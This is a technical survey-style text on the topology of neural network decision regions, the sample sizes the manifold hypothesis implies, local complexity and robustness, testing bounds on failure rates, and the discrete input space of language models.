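Guss and Salakhutdinov used networks with only two inputs so that they could compute the topology of the decision regions directly. They drew 5,000 points from discs and rings, with up to 30 separate parts and 30 loops, and trained each design from 100 random initialisations. Each data set required a minimum network width. For example, three-layer networks with fewer than four neurons in the first layer failed to learn a data set with two parts and one loop.

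In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim followed data sets through the layers of trained networks in more than 10,000 experiments. One network had two inputs and three neurons per layer, and learned to recognise five discs inside a square. From the second layer to the eighth, the disc class had 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1 separate parts. In nearly all the experiments, each class ended as a single part without holes. Networks with ReLU neurons simplified the data faster than networks with tanh neurons. The team's explanation is that ReLU can send many points to the same place, which changes the topology, whereas tanh keeps different points apart except for rounding errors.

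*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes part of this account. It reproduces the rapid fall in Betti numbers on smaller versions of three of the data sets, in which the class under study had nine parts and either no holes, nine loops or nine cavities. But it finds that genuine changes in topology happen much more gradually. The early layers may bend the data so that holes only seem to vanish. For instance, squeezing the 3 by 4 rectangle to 0.1 by 4 shortens the loop's range from 4–5 to 4–4.001, even though the four corners are still separate points.

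*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) studies the decision boundary itself. The method starts by joining nearby points only if their labels differ, so that the complex follows the boundary. One version adjusts the joining distance to the local scale of the data. The result still depends on the sample, and the method can miss a hole between the sampled points.

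A small ReLU network doesn't need sampling, because its linear regions and their faces form a complex. Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden develop this approach in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (2022). The hexagonal boundary in the worked example has six corners and six edges, so its boundary matrix is only 6 by 6. After reduction, five columns have a pivot and one is empty, so the boundary has exactly one part and one loop. Finding the regions is the difficult step, and Masden's exact calculations for random networks stopped at four inputs.

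### Filling loops in 150,528 dimensions

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) study decision regions without building a complex from sampled points. They take four images that a classifier gives the same label and connect them in a loop along paths that keep that label. They then try to fill the loop with a surface that has the same label throughout. If every loop in a region can be filled, the region's β₁ is zero.

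The program starts with a simple surface between the four images and runs the classifier on a grid of at least 16,641 points. If any point has the wrong label, it divides the surface into four patches, moves wrongly labelled corners back into the class, and repeats the process. The program accepts a patch without further checks once the patch's corners have the right label and are no more than about half a grey level apart.

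The test covered six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, with 1,000 loops for each, one per class. The program filled all 6,000 loops. The surfaces averaged 4,462 patches for Swin-T, the easiest network, and 24,248 for DenseNet-121, the hardest.

A method that fills every loop might be unable to detect holes, so Swaminathan and Akgün also tried theirs on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly left the loop around the hole unfilled when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. In a denser check of two of the ImageNet surfaces, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, and the six errors were all inside patches too small for the program to check.

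In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the program filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in randomly initialised ones. The random networks needed an adjustment to stop them from assigning almost every image to one class, so training may not explain the whole difference. An unfilled loop also doesn't prove there is a hole, because the program may have run out of refinement steps.

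If the ImageNet result holds for whole regions, β₁ is zero for every class in all six classifiers. It would then not distinguish these classifiers or measure how close an image is to the decision boundary. The loops also can't detect enclosed pockets. In three dimensions, a loop can slip around a ball but gets caught on an infinitely long pole. In 150,528 dimensions, an obstacle must extend in all but two of them to catch a loop, as the hole in the artificial region did in its own space. Finding a pocket by the same method would mean filling a closed surface around it with a 150,528-dimensional mesh, each cell of which has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ corners.

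## Whether low-dimensional data makes the sample sizes manageable

Ripser can find the loops in a sample of 2,000 points in seconds, but the surface the points came from may have different loops. A hole or fold that falls between the samples doesn't show up in the data, so no amount of computing power would reveal it.

If the manifold hypothesis is true, the sample sizes may be manageable, because the samples would only have to cover the data surface and not the whole space of possible pixel values. The number of samples needed depends on the surface's intrinsic dimension and on how it bends.

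### Covering a surface with samples

The *covering number* of a shape at scale r is the smallest number of balls of radius r needed to cover it. In d dimensions, a ball of radius r has rᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so covering the larger ball takes at least (1/r)ᵈ of the smaller ones. For r = 0.1, that is 10 balls in one dimension, 100 in two and 10⁴⁰ in 40. Curved surfaces follow the same pattern. *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) uses an upper limit of (c/r)ᵈ on the covering number, where d is the surface's intrinsic dimension and c is a constant. Placing a sample within distance r of every point on the surface takes at least as many samples as the covering number.

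How small r has to be depends on the surface's *reach*, which is the largest distance d such that every point closer than d to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. Two flat parallel sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1, because a point halfway between them is equally close to both. A small reach can therefore mean that a surface bends sharply or that two parts of it nearly touch.

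### How many samples reveal the holes

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, proved that random samples can reveal all the Betti numbers of a surface. Suppose the surface has d dimensions, no edge and a reach of τ. Draw n points from it uniformly at random and put a ball of radius ε around each, with ε less than τ/2. The union of the balls has the same Betti numbers as the surface with probability greater than 1 − p if

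$$n> A\left(\ln B+\ln\frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here A is the surface's volume divided by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius ε/4, and B is the same with radius ε/8. In both cases the theorem slightly reduces the ball's volume to allow for curvature.

The proof shows that if every point of the surface has a sample within ε/2, the union of balls can shrink onto the surface without opening or closing any hole. It then covers the surface with at most B balls of radius ε/4. If each ball contains a sample, every point has a sample within ε/2. Each ball holds at least a fraction 1/A of the surface, so all n samples miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − 1/A)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/A). The probability that at least one ball is empty is at most B times e^(−n/A), which is below p when n satisfies the inequality.

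For spheres of radius 1, with ε just under ½ and p = 5%, the theorem gives these sample sizes:

| Intrinsic dimension of the sphere | Samples that guarantee the right Betti numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 (a circle) | 175 |
| 2 (an ordinary sphere) | about 2,550 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 | 3 × 10³⁹ |

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and a better method might need fewer samples for a shape as simple as a sphere. But no method can avoid the exponential growth for every surface. Suppose the data lie on a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 1 and a separate one of radius 0.1. The small sphere has about 10⁻⁴⁰ of the total volume, so it takes about 10⁴⁰ samples to land on it once. Until then, the data look exactly like samples from a single sphere. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) derives lower limits of this kind on the error of any method,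 under several assumptions about noise.

The approach can work on real images when there are very few dimensions. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) cites a study of 3-by-3-pixel patches taken from photographs. Each patch is a point in nine dimensions, and the patches lie near a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle.

### How precisely samples can locate a surface

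A less ambitious aim is to find roughly where the surface is. The usual measure of error is the *Hausdorff distance*, the furthest that any point of either the true or the estimated surface lies from the other surface. Statisticians then ask how fast the error of the best possible method shrinks on the least favourable surface, which they call the *minimax rate*. Genovese and colleagues studied noisy samples that lie off the surface in a perpendicular direction, by less than its reach. They found that the error shrinks as

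$$n^{-2/(d+2)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor.

The exponent comes from comparing a flat sheet with the same sheet with a small smooth bump of height γ. The reach limits how sharply the bump can curve, so its width must be at least proportional to √γ. The narrowest such bump covers a share of the sheet proportional to γ^(d/2). The noise spreads the samples over a layer around the sheet, and the bump shifts this layer by only γ, so only a fraction of the samples near the bump, proportional to γ, can distinguish the two surfaces. The share of all samples that can do so is therefore proportional to γ^((d+2)/2). The bump starts to become detectable when n times this quantity is about 1, which happens when γ is about n^(−2/(d+2)).

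This also explains why the ambient dimension, D, doesn't appear in the exponent. The bump spreads along the d directions of the sheet and rises in one perpendicular direction, so it doesn't change the samples' positions in the other D − d − 1 directions. But D still matters in the proof that some method achieves the rate. Genovese and colleagues count the possible surfaces by dividing the ambient space into cubes, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with D. Their theorem holds only for sufficiently large n, and a large D may raise that threshold.

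With 40 intrinsic dimensions and all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10²¹ samples. Halving the error multiplies the number of samples by 2²¹, or about two million. A million samples would give an error of about 0.5.

The constants can change these figures greatly. If the reach is 1, a smooth bump of height 0.1 has a radius of about 0.62. On a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1, the bump covers one part in 150 million, so a few hundred million samples would probably include one from it. On a 40-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, the shape that Genovese and colleagues use in their proof, the same bump covers about two parts in 10²⁹. The figure of 10²¹ therefore illustrates how the requirement grows, and the number for a particular surface could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower.

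Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, derive rates for samples with little or no noise. They also cover the surface's *tangent space* at each sample, which is the flat space that best fits the surface there, and its curvature. A measure of smoothness, k, says how many derivatives of the surface they assume to be under control. The best possible errors shrink as n^(−k/d) for position, n^(−(k−1)/d) for tangent spaces and n^(−(k−2)/d) for curvature, again up to logarithmic factors. For 40 intrinsic dimensions and an error of 0.1, these rates give:

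| Quantity | Samples if k = 2 | Samples if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Tangent spaces | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Curvature | No number is enough | 10⁴⁰ |

The method behind these rates fits a polynomial to the samples around each point. Neighbouring samples are about n^(−1/d) apart, and a polynomial of degree k − 1 leaves an error proportional to the k-th power of that distance. Each derivative reduces that power by one, so slopes are harder to estimate than positions, and curvature is harder still.

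Extra smoothness lowers the sample size the formula gives, but the formula leaves out constants that would have to account for the number of polynomial coefficients. For k = 40, it gives an error of 0.1 with only ten samples, although a polynomial of degree 39 in 40 variables has about 5 × 10²² coefficients.

For local measurements, an analyst needs the tangent spaces to restrict the pullback metric to the data surface. How accurately they can be estimated also depends on the reach. Aamari and Levrard prove that if the reach can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case error for a tangent space stays at ½ or more for any number of samples, because two sheets can pass so close together that no method can tell which one a point belongs to.

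### How many dimensions images have

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of common image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. On a d-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The 20th-nearest neighbour should therefore be about 20^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest one. This ratio is about 4.5 in two dimensions and 1.08 in 40.

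The estimates depend on how many neighbours the calculation uses. The table gives the range of estimates for three collections, and the sample sizes that the rate of Genovese and colleagues implies for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Collection | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Images available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 3 × 10⁴ to 3 × 10⁷ | under 100,000 |
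| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 3 × 10⁷ to 10¹⁴ | under 100,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10²² | over 1 million |

The data's low intrinsic dimension does reduce the number of samples needed. At the lowest estimates of that dimension, MNIST has enough images, but ImageNet would still need about 100 million times as many as it has.

Pope and colleagues checked their method on artificial photographs of basenji dogs from an image generator, BigGAN. They varied only ten of its 128 input numbers, so the images could have at most ten intrinsic dimensions, and the estimates were near ten. They also trained networks to tell basenjis from beagles in generated images. Data with more intrinsic dimensions required more training examples for the same accuracy, whereas enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side made little difference. This is a fairly weak test of whether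 the ambient dimension matters, because enlarging an image this way only repeats its pixels. Collections of real photographs with higher estimated dimensions also generally required more examples, though there were exceptions.

The estimates may be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested the same kind of estimator on surfaces of known dimension and found that it underestimates by more as the dimension grows. High dimensions may be hard to measure because the distances change so little. The ratio of the 20th neighbour's distance to the nearest neighbour's only drops from 1.08 to 1.04 between 40 and 80 dimensions. Every two dimensions that the estimate misses multiply the required number of samples by ten. If ImageNet really had 80 intrinsic dimensions, reaching an error of 0.1 would take 10⁴¹ samples.

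Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates can get even the direction of a change wrong. Most network layers are *Lipschitz* functions, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a function can lower the intrinsic dimension of the data but can't raise it. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of image classifiers and of language models such as Llama 3.1. Researchers have often read meaning into this rise, but it must come from something other than the intrinsic dimension.

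### Whether real data meet the assumptions

The theorems assume that the data lie on or near a surface with a limited volume and a reach above some minimum. Fefferman and colleagues designed a test of that assumption for a given dimension d, volume V, reach τ and mean squared distance ε from the data to the surface. The test shows either that some surface meets these limits to within a factor C, which depends on d, or that no surface meets limits stricter by a factor C. Both are true when a surface meets the looser limits but none meets the stricter ones.

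The number of samples the test needs depends on d and not on D, but it is at least proportional to V/τᵈ. For a volume of 1, a reach of 0.1 and 40 dimensions, V/τᵈ is 10⁴⁰. The bound on the test's computation is exponential in the number of samples, so the test isn't practical even for surfaces with few dimensions. It proves that the question can be answered in principle, but nobody can use it to check ImageNet.

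Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) report in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that common image collections lie on several disconnected surfaces with different intrinsic dimensions, and they argue against modelling images as a single surface. Separate surfaces could require fewer samples. If ImageNet consisted of 1,000 separate surfaces with 20 dimensions each, locating one to within 0.1 would take 10¹¹ samples and locating all of them 10¹⁴, compared with 10²¹ for a single 40-dimensional surface. But the surface with the most dimensions would account for most of the samples, and a small gap between two surfaces would reduce the reach.

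Noise is a more serious problem, and it makes the ambient dimension matter again. Genovese and colleagues assume that noise never moves a point further than the reach. Independent noise in every pixel easily violates this assumption, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of one grey level per value moves an ImageNet photograph by about 1.5. *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss* (2011) proves that when noise is normally distributed in every direction, no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of samples. Halving this limit requires squaring the number of samples, for example from a million to a trillion.

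*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (2023) describes an experiment that samples points from a circle and adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate. In two dimensions, the noise pushes some points towards the middle, so the loop fills in earlier. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but all the distances become similar and the loop can no longer be distinguished from many false ones. For a circle of radius 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the noise adds about 6.25 to every squared distance in 50 dimensions, whereas the true squared distances range only from 0 to 4. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024) proves that persistent homology becomes unreliable with few samples and high-dimensional noise. It finds that the problem lessens if the dimension is first reduced with a normalised form of principal component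 analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that learning is easy either. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) constructs gently bending curves that pass through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. Data on such a curve have one intrinsic dimension, but learning a network with one hidden layer from them can be as hard as learning it from the corners themselves. Methods that rely on averages over the data, which include most practical training methods, need exponentially many steps to do this. For 784 inputs, the cube has about 10²³⁶ corners, so a curve that visits even a tiny fraction of them is extremely long.

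Kiani and colleagues also prove that the sample size is manageable when a surface has a fixed intrinsic dimension d and a moderate volume V. About V/εᵈ samples, up to logarithmic factors, then cover the surface to within ε, and a learner can predict the output at a new point by copying the output of a nearby sample. They expect real data to fall between these extremes, with an intrinsic dimension that varies from place to place.

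### New images outside the old ones

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Some researchers say a network interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, getting a new input to fall inside takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d training points, or about 10¹³ for 100 dimensions.

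A low intrinsic dimension doesn't make the sample sizes manageable. On a circle, the convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon, and every new point on the circle lies outside it. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be large even for a curve. Balestriero and colleagues tested MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, and found that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they included more pixels. The same happened with the features of a trained classifier. With ten of its 512 features, at least 90% of the test images were inside the hull, but with 30 features the shares were 14% for MNIST, 0% for CIFAR and 1% for ImageNet.

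Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees about the features. He compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers with an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few numbers. In the compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull. The compression may have contributed to this result. When Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions, many corners appeared inside the hull of the others, although none are.

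Both papers conclude that being inside the hull does not determine whether a network predicts well. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all test images lie outside the hull of the training images, but only by a limited distance. A test image can be outside the hull and still be close to the training images in the ways that matter for its label.

### Why networks predict well anyway

By 2021, the best ImageNet classifiers in the comparison by Pope and colleagues were right about 89% of the time, although ImageNet has around 10¹⁵ times fewer images than the 10²¹ in the example. This is possible because predicting labels is a different task from recovering a shape. The Hausdorff distance depends on the single worst point, and missing a hole changes a Betti number by one, however small the hole is, whereas accuracy is an average over typical inputs. In the example of the 40-dimensional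 ball, a network that mislabelled every point on the bump would be wrong on only one input in 150 million.

A label also contains much less information than a position. Suppose the data fill a 40-dimensional ball and a hyperplane separates the two classes. About 40 numbers describe the hyperplane, and a few thousand labelled examples are typically enough to place it with about 99% accuracy. Those examples reveal almost nothing about small bumps or holes elsewhere.

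Real class boundaries are more complicated than a hyperplane. Pope and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of samples needed to learn a boundary grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, even if the boundary is fairly smooth. The generated images in the dog experiment had up to 128 intrinsic dimensions. With 128, locating a worst-case boundary to within 0.1 would take about 10⁶⁵ samples, far more than any classifier has ever trained on. But networks often learn image classes from a few hundred or a few thousand examples each, so the boundaries between everyday categories are probably much simpler than the worst case, and the design of image networks may suit them.

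A researcher studying a trained network can test it on new inputs as well as on its training data. An image generator can supply as many images as needed, although these come from the generator's surface rather than that of real photographs. The limit is then computing rather than data. At a billion images per second, generating and testing 10²¹ images would take about 32,000 years.

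## Whether slices and neighbourhoods reveal the whole

Nobody can test 10²¹ images one by one, but researchers can study small parts of the input space much more thoroughly. They can draw every linear region on a single plane, or count the boundaries that pass close to chosen images. Both methods are feasible for networks with thousands of inputs, but it is harder to know whether their results hold elsewhere in the input space.

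### Drawing every region on a plane

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, describe a program that maps a two-dimensional slice exactly. The user chooses a plane, often the one through three images, and a polygon on it as the frame. If x₀ is a point on the plane and u and v are two perpendicular directions in it, every point on the plane has the form x₀ + su + tv. A first-layer neuron with weights w and constant b then has the sum

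$$(w\cdot u)\,s+(w\cdot v)\,t+(w\cdot x_0+b),$$

which is zero along a line. The number of inputs affects only the three dot products, and the rest of the work takes place in two dimensions.

The seven-region example network has only two inputs, so the plane is its whole input space. If the frame is a square with corners at (±3, ±3), the three first-layer lines cross each other at three points and meet the frame at six more. SplineCam joins neighbouring points along each line and along the frame to form a graph, then finds the polygons in it. It starts from an edge of the frame and finds the shortest other path between that edge's two ends, which completes one polygon. The next searches start from the edges of that polygon. Each inner edge borders two polygons, so SplineCam uses it twice.

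This gives seven polygons. SplineCam then cuts each polygon along the second layer's boundaries and repeats the process for each later layer. Drammis and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer procedure, but with linear programs instead of a search for polygons.

In 2023, SplineCam took 134 seconds to find about 132,000 regions in an untrained network with one layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs and 8 million parameters. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, or roughly 400 times as long per region. The experiments used a machine with eight 48-gigabyte graphics processors. They also replaced max-pooling in the VGG networks with average pooling for simplicity, so the resulting maps describe slightly altered networks.

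These maps are useful for comparing networks on the same plane. On one slice through the space of MNIST digits, a fully connected network had 318 regions and a convolutional network with fewer parameters had 8,814. The convolutional network's average region had the area of a square with sides of about 0.003. A Jacobian is exact only inside its own region, so in this network it stops being exact after a very small step.

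### More dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues leave extending SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices for future work. Zaslavsky's formula shows how quickly the task grows. The table gives the maximum number of regions for one layer of 1,000 neurons and the time needed to compute them at 1,000 per second, about SplineCam's speed on the one-layer network.

| Dimensions of the slice | Maximum number of regions | Time |
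|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 167 million | 46 hours |
| 4 | 42 billion | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 260 years |

The times are optimistic, because regions with more dimensions have more faces and corners to compute.

Other methods map a bounded part of the full input space instead of a slice. *AffineLens* (2026) does this with linear programs, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, move from region to region until they have found every region in a chosen box. They studied small ReLU networks with few inputs. When they gave a network more randomly labelled points to learn, it often ended up with far fewer regions in the box, and in the hardest cases it failed to form a useful decision boundary. They also prove a limit on the number of pieces along any straight line, but warn that this does not directly imply what they observed in higher dimensions.

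### Counting boundaries near data

*Local complexity* is the density of region boundaries around an input. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate it without finding any regions. They usually choose 25 random perpendicular directions and take a step of 0.005 forwards and backwards along each, which gives 50 points around the input. They run these points through the network and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others.

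In the small network, for example, the point (0.45, 0.45) has four surrounding points when the steps along the two axes are 0.2. Neurons 1 and 2 are on at all four. Neuron 3's sum is −0.1 at two of them and 0.3 at the other two, so its boundary passes between the two pairs. The second-layer neuron with the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2 is off at all four. Only neuron 3 switches, so the local complexity is 1.

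For the first layer, this count includes exactly the boundaries that cut the shape spanned by the points. For later layers it is an approximation, because a boundary can fold and pass between the points without separating them. Humayun and colleagues compared their counts with SplineCam's on a small MNIST network at 20 stages of training, and the two rose and fell together. The estimate is also fast, taking about 28 seconds on one graphics processor to measure 1,000 ImageNet photographs in an 18-layer classifier.

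The count can miss most of the boundaries within 0.005 of the image, though, because a random direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR10 images is nearly perpendicular to any given neuron's weight vector. Even the best aligned of 25 random steps typically moves only about 4% of its length towards the neuron's boundary, so a step of 0.005 detects a first-layer boundary only if it lies within about 0.0002 of the image. Counts from different stages of training can still be compared.

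### What local complexity tracked during training

In most of the networks that Humayun and colleagues trained, local complexity fell, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the networks became more robust to adversarial attacks, often long after their accuracy on ordinary test images had stopped improving. One of these networks had four layers of 200 neurons and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. Its second fall in local complexity and its gain in robustness both began after about 10,000 steps.

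Adding *batch normalisation*, a common step that rescales each neuron's sums using averages over a batch of inputs, eliminated the late gain in robustness or delayed it considerably. In an 18-layer network with batch normalisation trained on all of ImageNet, local complexity kept rising.

Patel and Montúfar offer a partial explanation for the link between low local complexity and robustness. They prove that low local complexity, as they define it, limits the average size of the network's gradient over the data. Small gradients make it harder for standard attacks to find a harmful change to the input. However, the limit also depends on how much the later layers can stretch distances. When the initial weights were twice the usual size, local complexity and the average gradient fell together late in training. With weights of the usual size, local complexity still fell and robustness still improved,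 but the gradient sometimes rose, so the theory can't fully explain the link.

Local complexity has also been measured in language models, but its meaning there is less clear. Their smooth neurons have no region boundaries, so the measure counts only the neurons whose sums change sign. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at different stages of training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, local complexity fell as the model became more robust to small changes in its token embeddings. A few hidden activations also became much larger than the rest, and the team argues that these push inputs away from the boundaries.

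To test this, they set the four largest activations to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1, and the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but zeroing the largest activations also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the model could explain some of the lost robustness.

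### Where the boundaries went

The MNIST experiments of Humayun and colleagues also show how a sample can mislead. Late in training, average local complexity fell around training images, test images and random points in the input space. When the team used SplineCam to draw planes through training images, they found that many boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, where few of the sampled points lay. The three averages alone might have suggested that the network was losing boundaries everywhere.

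They later compared four slices of equal area from one network at the same training step. Two slices near the decision boundary had 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and two further away had 33,273 and 32,018. An estimate for the whole input space could therefore vary nearly fourfold depending on which slice it was based on. Özkan and Hirsch's counts for tumour patients similarly depended on the choice of line.

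The SplineCam paper nevertheless suggests that a single slice might be enough to describe the regions around an image. Humayun and colleagues drew 20 randomly oriented squares around each of five training images. The average region area varied 13 to 30 times less between squares than individual region areas varied within the most uneven square. An average over many regions normally varies less than the regions themselves, so a better test would compare the variation between squares with the average area. The squares around each image also shared the same centre and had sides of only about 0.07, so the experiment gives little evidence about the rest of the space.

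### What a random plane misses

Random planes can also give similar results because they all miss the same thing. The images in that experiment have 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, so the input space has 12,288 dimensions. Twenty planes through one image span at most 40 of them, which leaves at least 12,248 dimensions perpendicular to every plane.

Suppose a classifier mislabels every input inside a ball of radius r, whose centre is a distance R from a correctly labelled photograph. In a space of D dimensions, a random plane through the photograph hits the ball with probability

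$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^{D-2}.$$

Suppose a ball of radius r is centred at distance R from a photograph in input space, with r < R. A random two-dimensional slice through the photograph meets the ball with probability (r/R)^(d−2), where d is the number of input dimensions. If r = 0.99R, the ball's surface comes within 0.01R of the photograph. The slice meets this ball with probability 0.99 in three dimensions, but only about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ in 12,288 dimensions.

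A flat decision boundary is easier for a random plane to hit, but with 12,288 dimensions, half of all random planes through the photograph show the boundary at least 94 times as far away as it is. An analyst who looks only at random planes could therefore conclude that a network is robust when a simple attack would fool it. A plane that contains the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores can show the true distance, and finding that gradient takes one backward pass.

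Planes through three images have a different bias, because they contain only weighted sums of those images, with weights that add up to 1. Such a plane can show how the network treats blends of the three images, but a fourth photograph will almost never lie on it. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes that it is not trivial to reduce a task to two dimensions so that SplineCam can handle it.

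### What a random sample can establish

If SplineCam finds a mislabelled region on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, that proves the region exists without further sampling. Finding none proves nothing about the rest of the space, because a plane has zero volume in any space with more than two dimensions.

An analyst who draws inputs independently at random from a stated distribution, such as photographs uploaded to a particular website, can estimate any average over that distribution, with an error bar. For example, the analyst could estimate the network's average local complexity around those photographs. The error bar can be misleading if a few rare inputs contribute most of the average.

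A sample can also limit how often a network fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of the inputs from the distribution. The probability that m independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ᵐ. If an analyst sees no failures, the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^m=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

If a network is tested on a million inputs and never fails, its failure rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If users then send a billion inputs a day from the same distribution, there could be up to about 3,000 failures a day. Showing by direct testing that the rate is below one in a trillion would take about three trillion inputs with no failure, so estimating the rates of much rarer outputs requires other methods.

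Each random slice counts as one observation, however many regions it contains. If an analyst draws 20 random planes with 100,000 regions each and finds no mislabelled region, the analyst can conclude from the exact formula only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 14% of such planes contain one.

The bound also doesn't cover inputs drawn from a different distribution, unless the two distributions are related. If no input is more than k times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate is below about 3k/m. The value of k might be 10 for a new group of users who send mostly similar photographs, but it has no useful limit for an attacker who searches for failures, because the attacker may send images that the original distribution almost never produces.

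To rule out every failure in a neighbourhood, an analyst has to account for every input in it. This is easy inside one linear region. At the point (0.2, 0.2) in the seven-region network, the nearest region boundary is 0.2 away. Within that distance, the second output minus the first is 1 − 3x₁ − x₂. This difference is 0.2 at the point itself, and the nearest tie is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06, away, so the second output is larger for every input closer than that. If a neighbourhood crosses many boundaries, the analyst has to check every region in it or prove a bound that covers them all.

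## Whether token inputs give a language model an input space with a geometry

The neighbourhood of a photograph contains every slightly brighter or darker version of it. A text has no such neighbourhood, because nobody can change a word by one per cent. A *prompt*, the text that a user gives a language model, is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens to choose from, the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

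$$128{,}000^{1000}\approx 10^{5107}.$$

Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, but the model accepts every one. They are isolated points with no other prompts in between, so most of the tools in the earlier sections don't work on them. A derivative is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input as the input change shrinks to zero, but a prompt can't change by less than one token. Curvature is undefined too, because it depends on derivatives. The set of prompts also has no volume, although an analyst can count prompts instead.

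Even the intrinsic dimension of token inputs is trivial. One definition measures how fast the share of the data within a distance r of a point falls as r approaches zero. Once r is smaller than the distance to the nearest other point, the share stops falling, so the dimension is exactly zero, as Schulte and Rügamer conclude for token inputs. The layers they study can't raise the dimension, so it stays at zero throughout the model. The positive estimates that researchers report for language models must therefore describe how the points are spread out at larger scales.

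Researchers can still study small changes to a prompt by running the model on the changed versions. A 1,000-token prompt has about 128 million variants that differ from it in one token and about 8 × 10¹⁵ that differ in two.

### No agreed distance between prompts

Replacing one token is a small change only if we measure distance by counting edits. Other measures give different results. The table compares three sentences with "The bridge is safe", ignoring capital letters and treating each word as one token.

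| Sentence | Words to insert, delete or replace | Distance between average embeddings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is not safe | 1 | Small | Opposite |
| Safe is the bridge | 4 | 0 | The same |
| You can cross without danger | 5 | Probably larger | Nearly the same |

The table uses average embeddings because sentences of different lengths are points in different spaces, with no straight-line distance between them. Adding "not" moves the average by one fifth of the distance between the embedding of "not" and the old average. Adding it to a 1,000-token contract would move the contract's average by about a thousandth of the corresponding distance, but could still reverse an obligation. Averages also ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average embedding.

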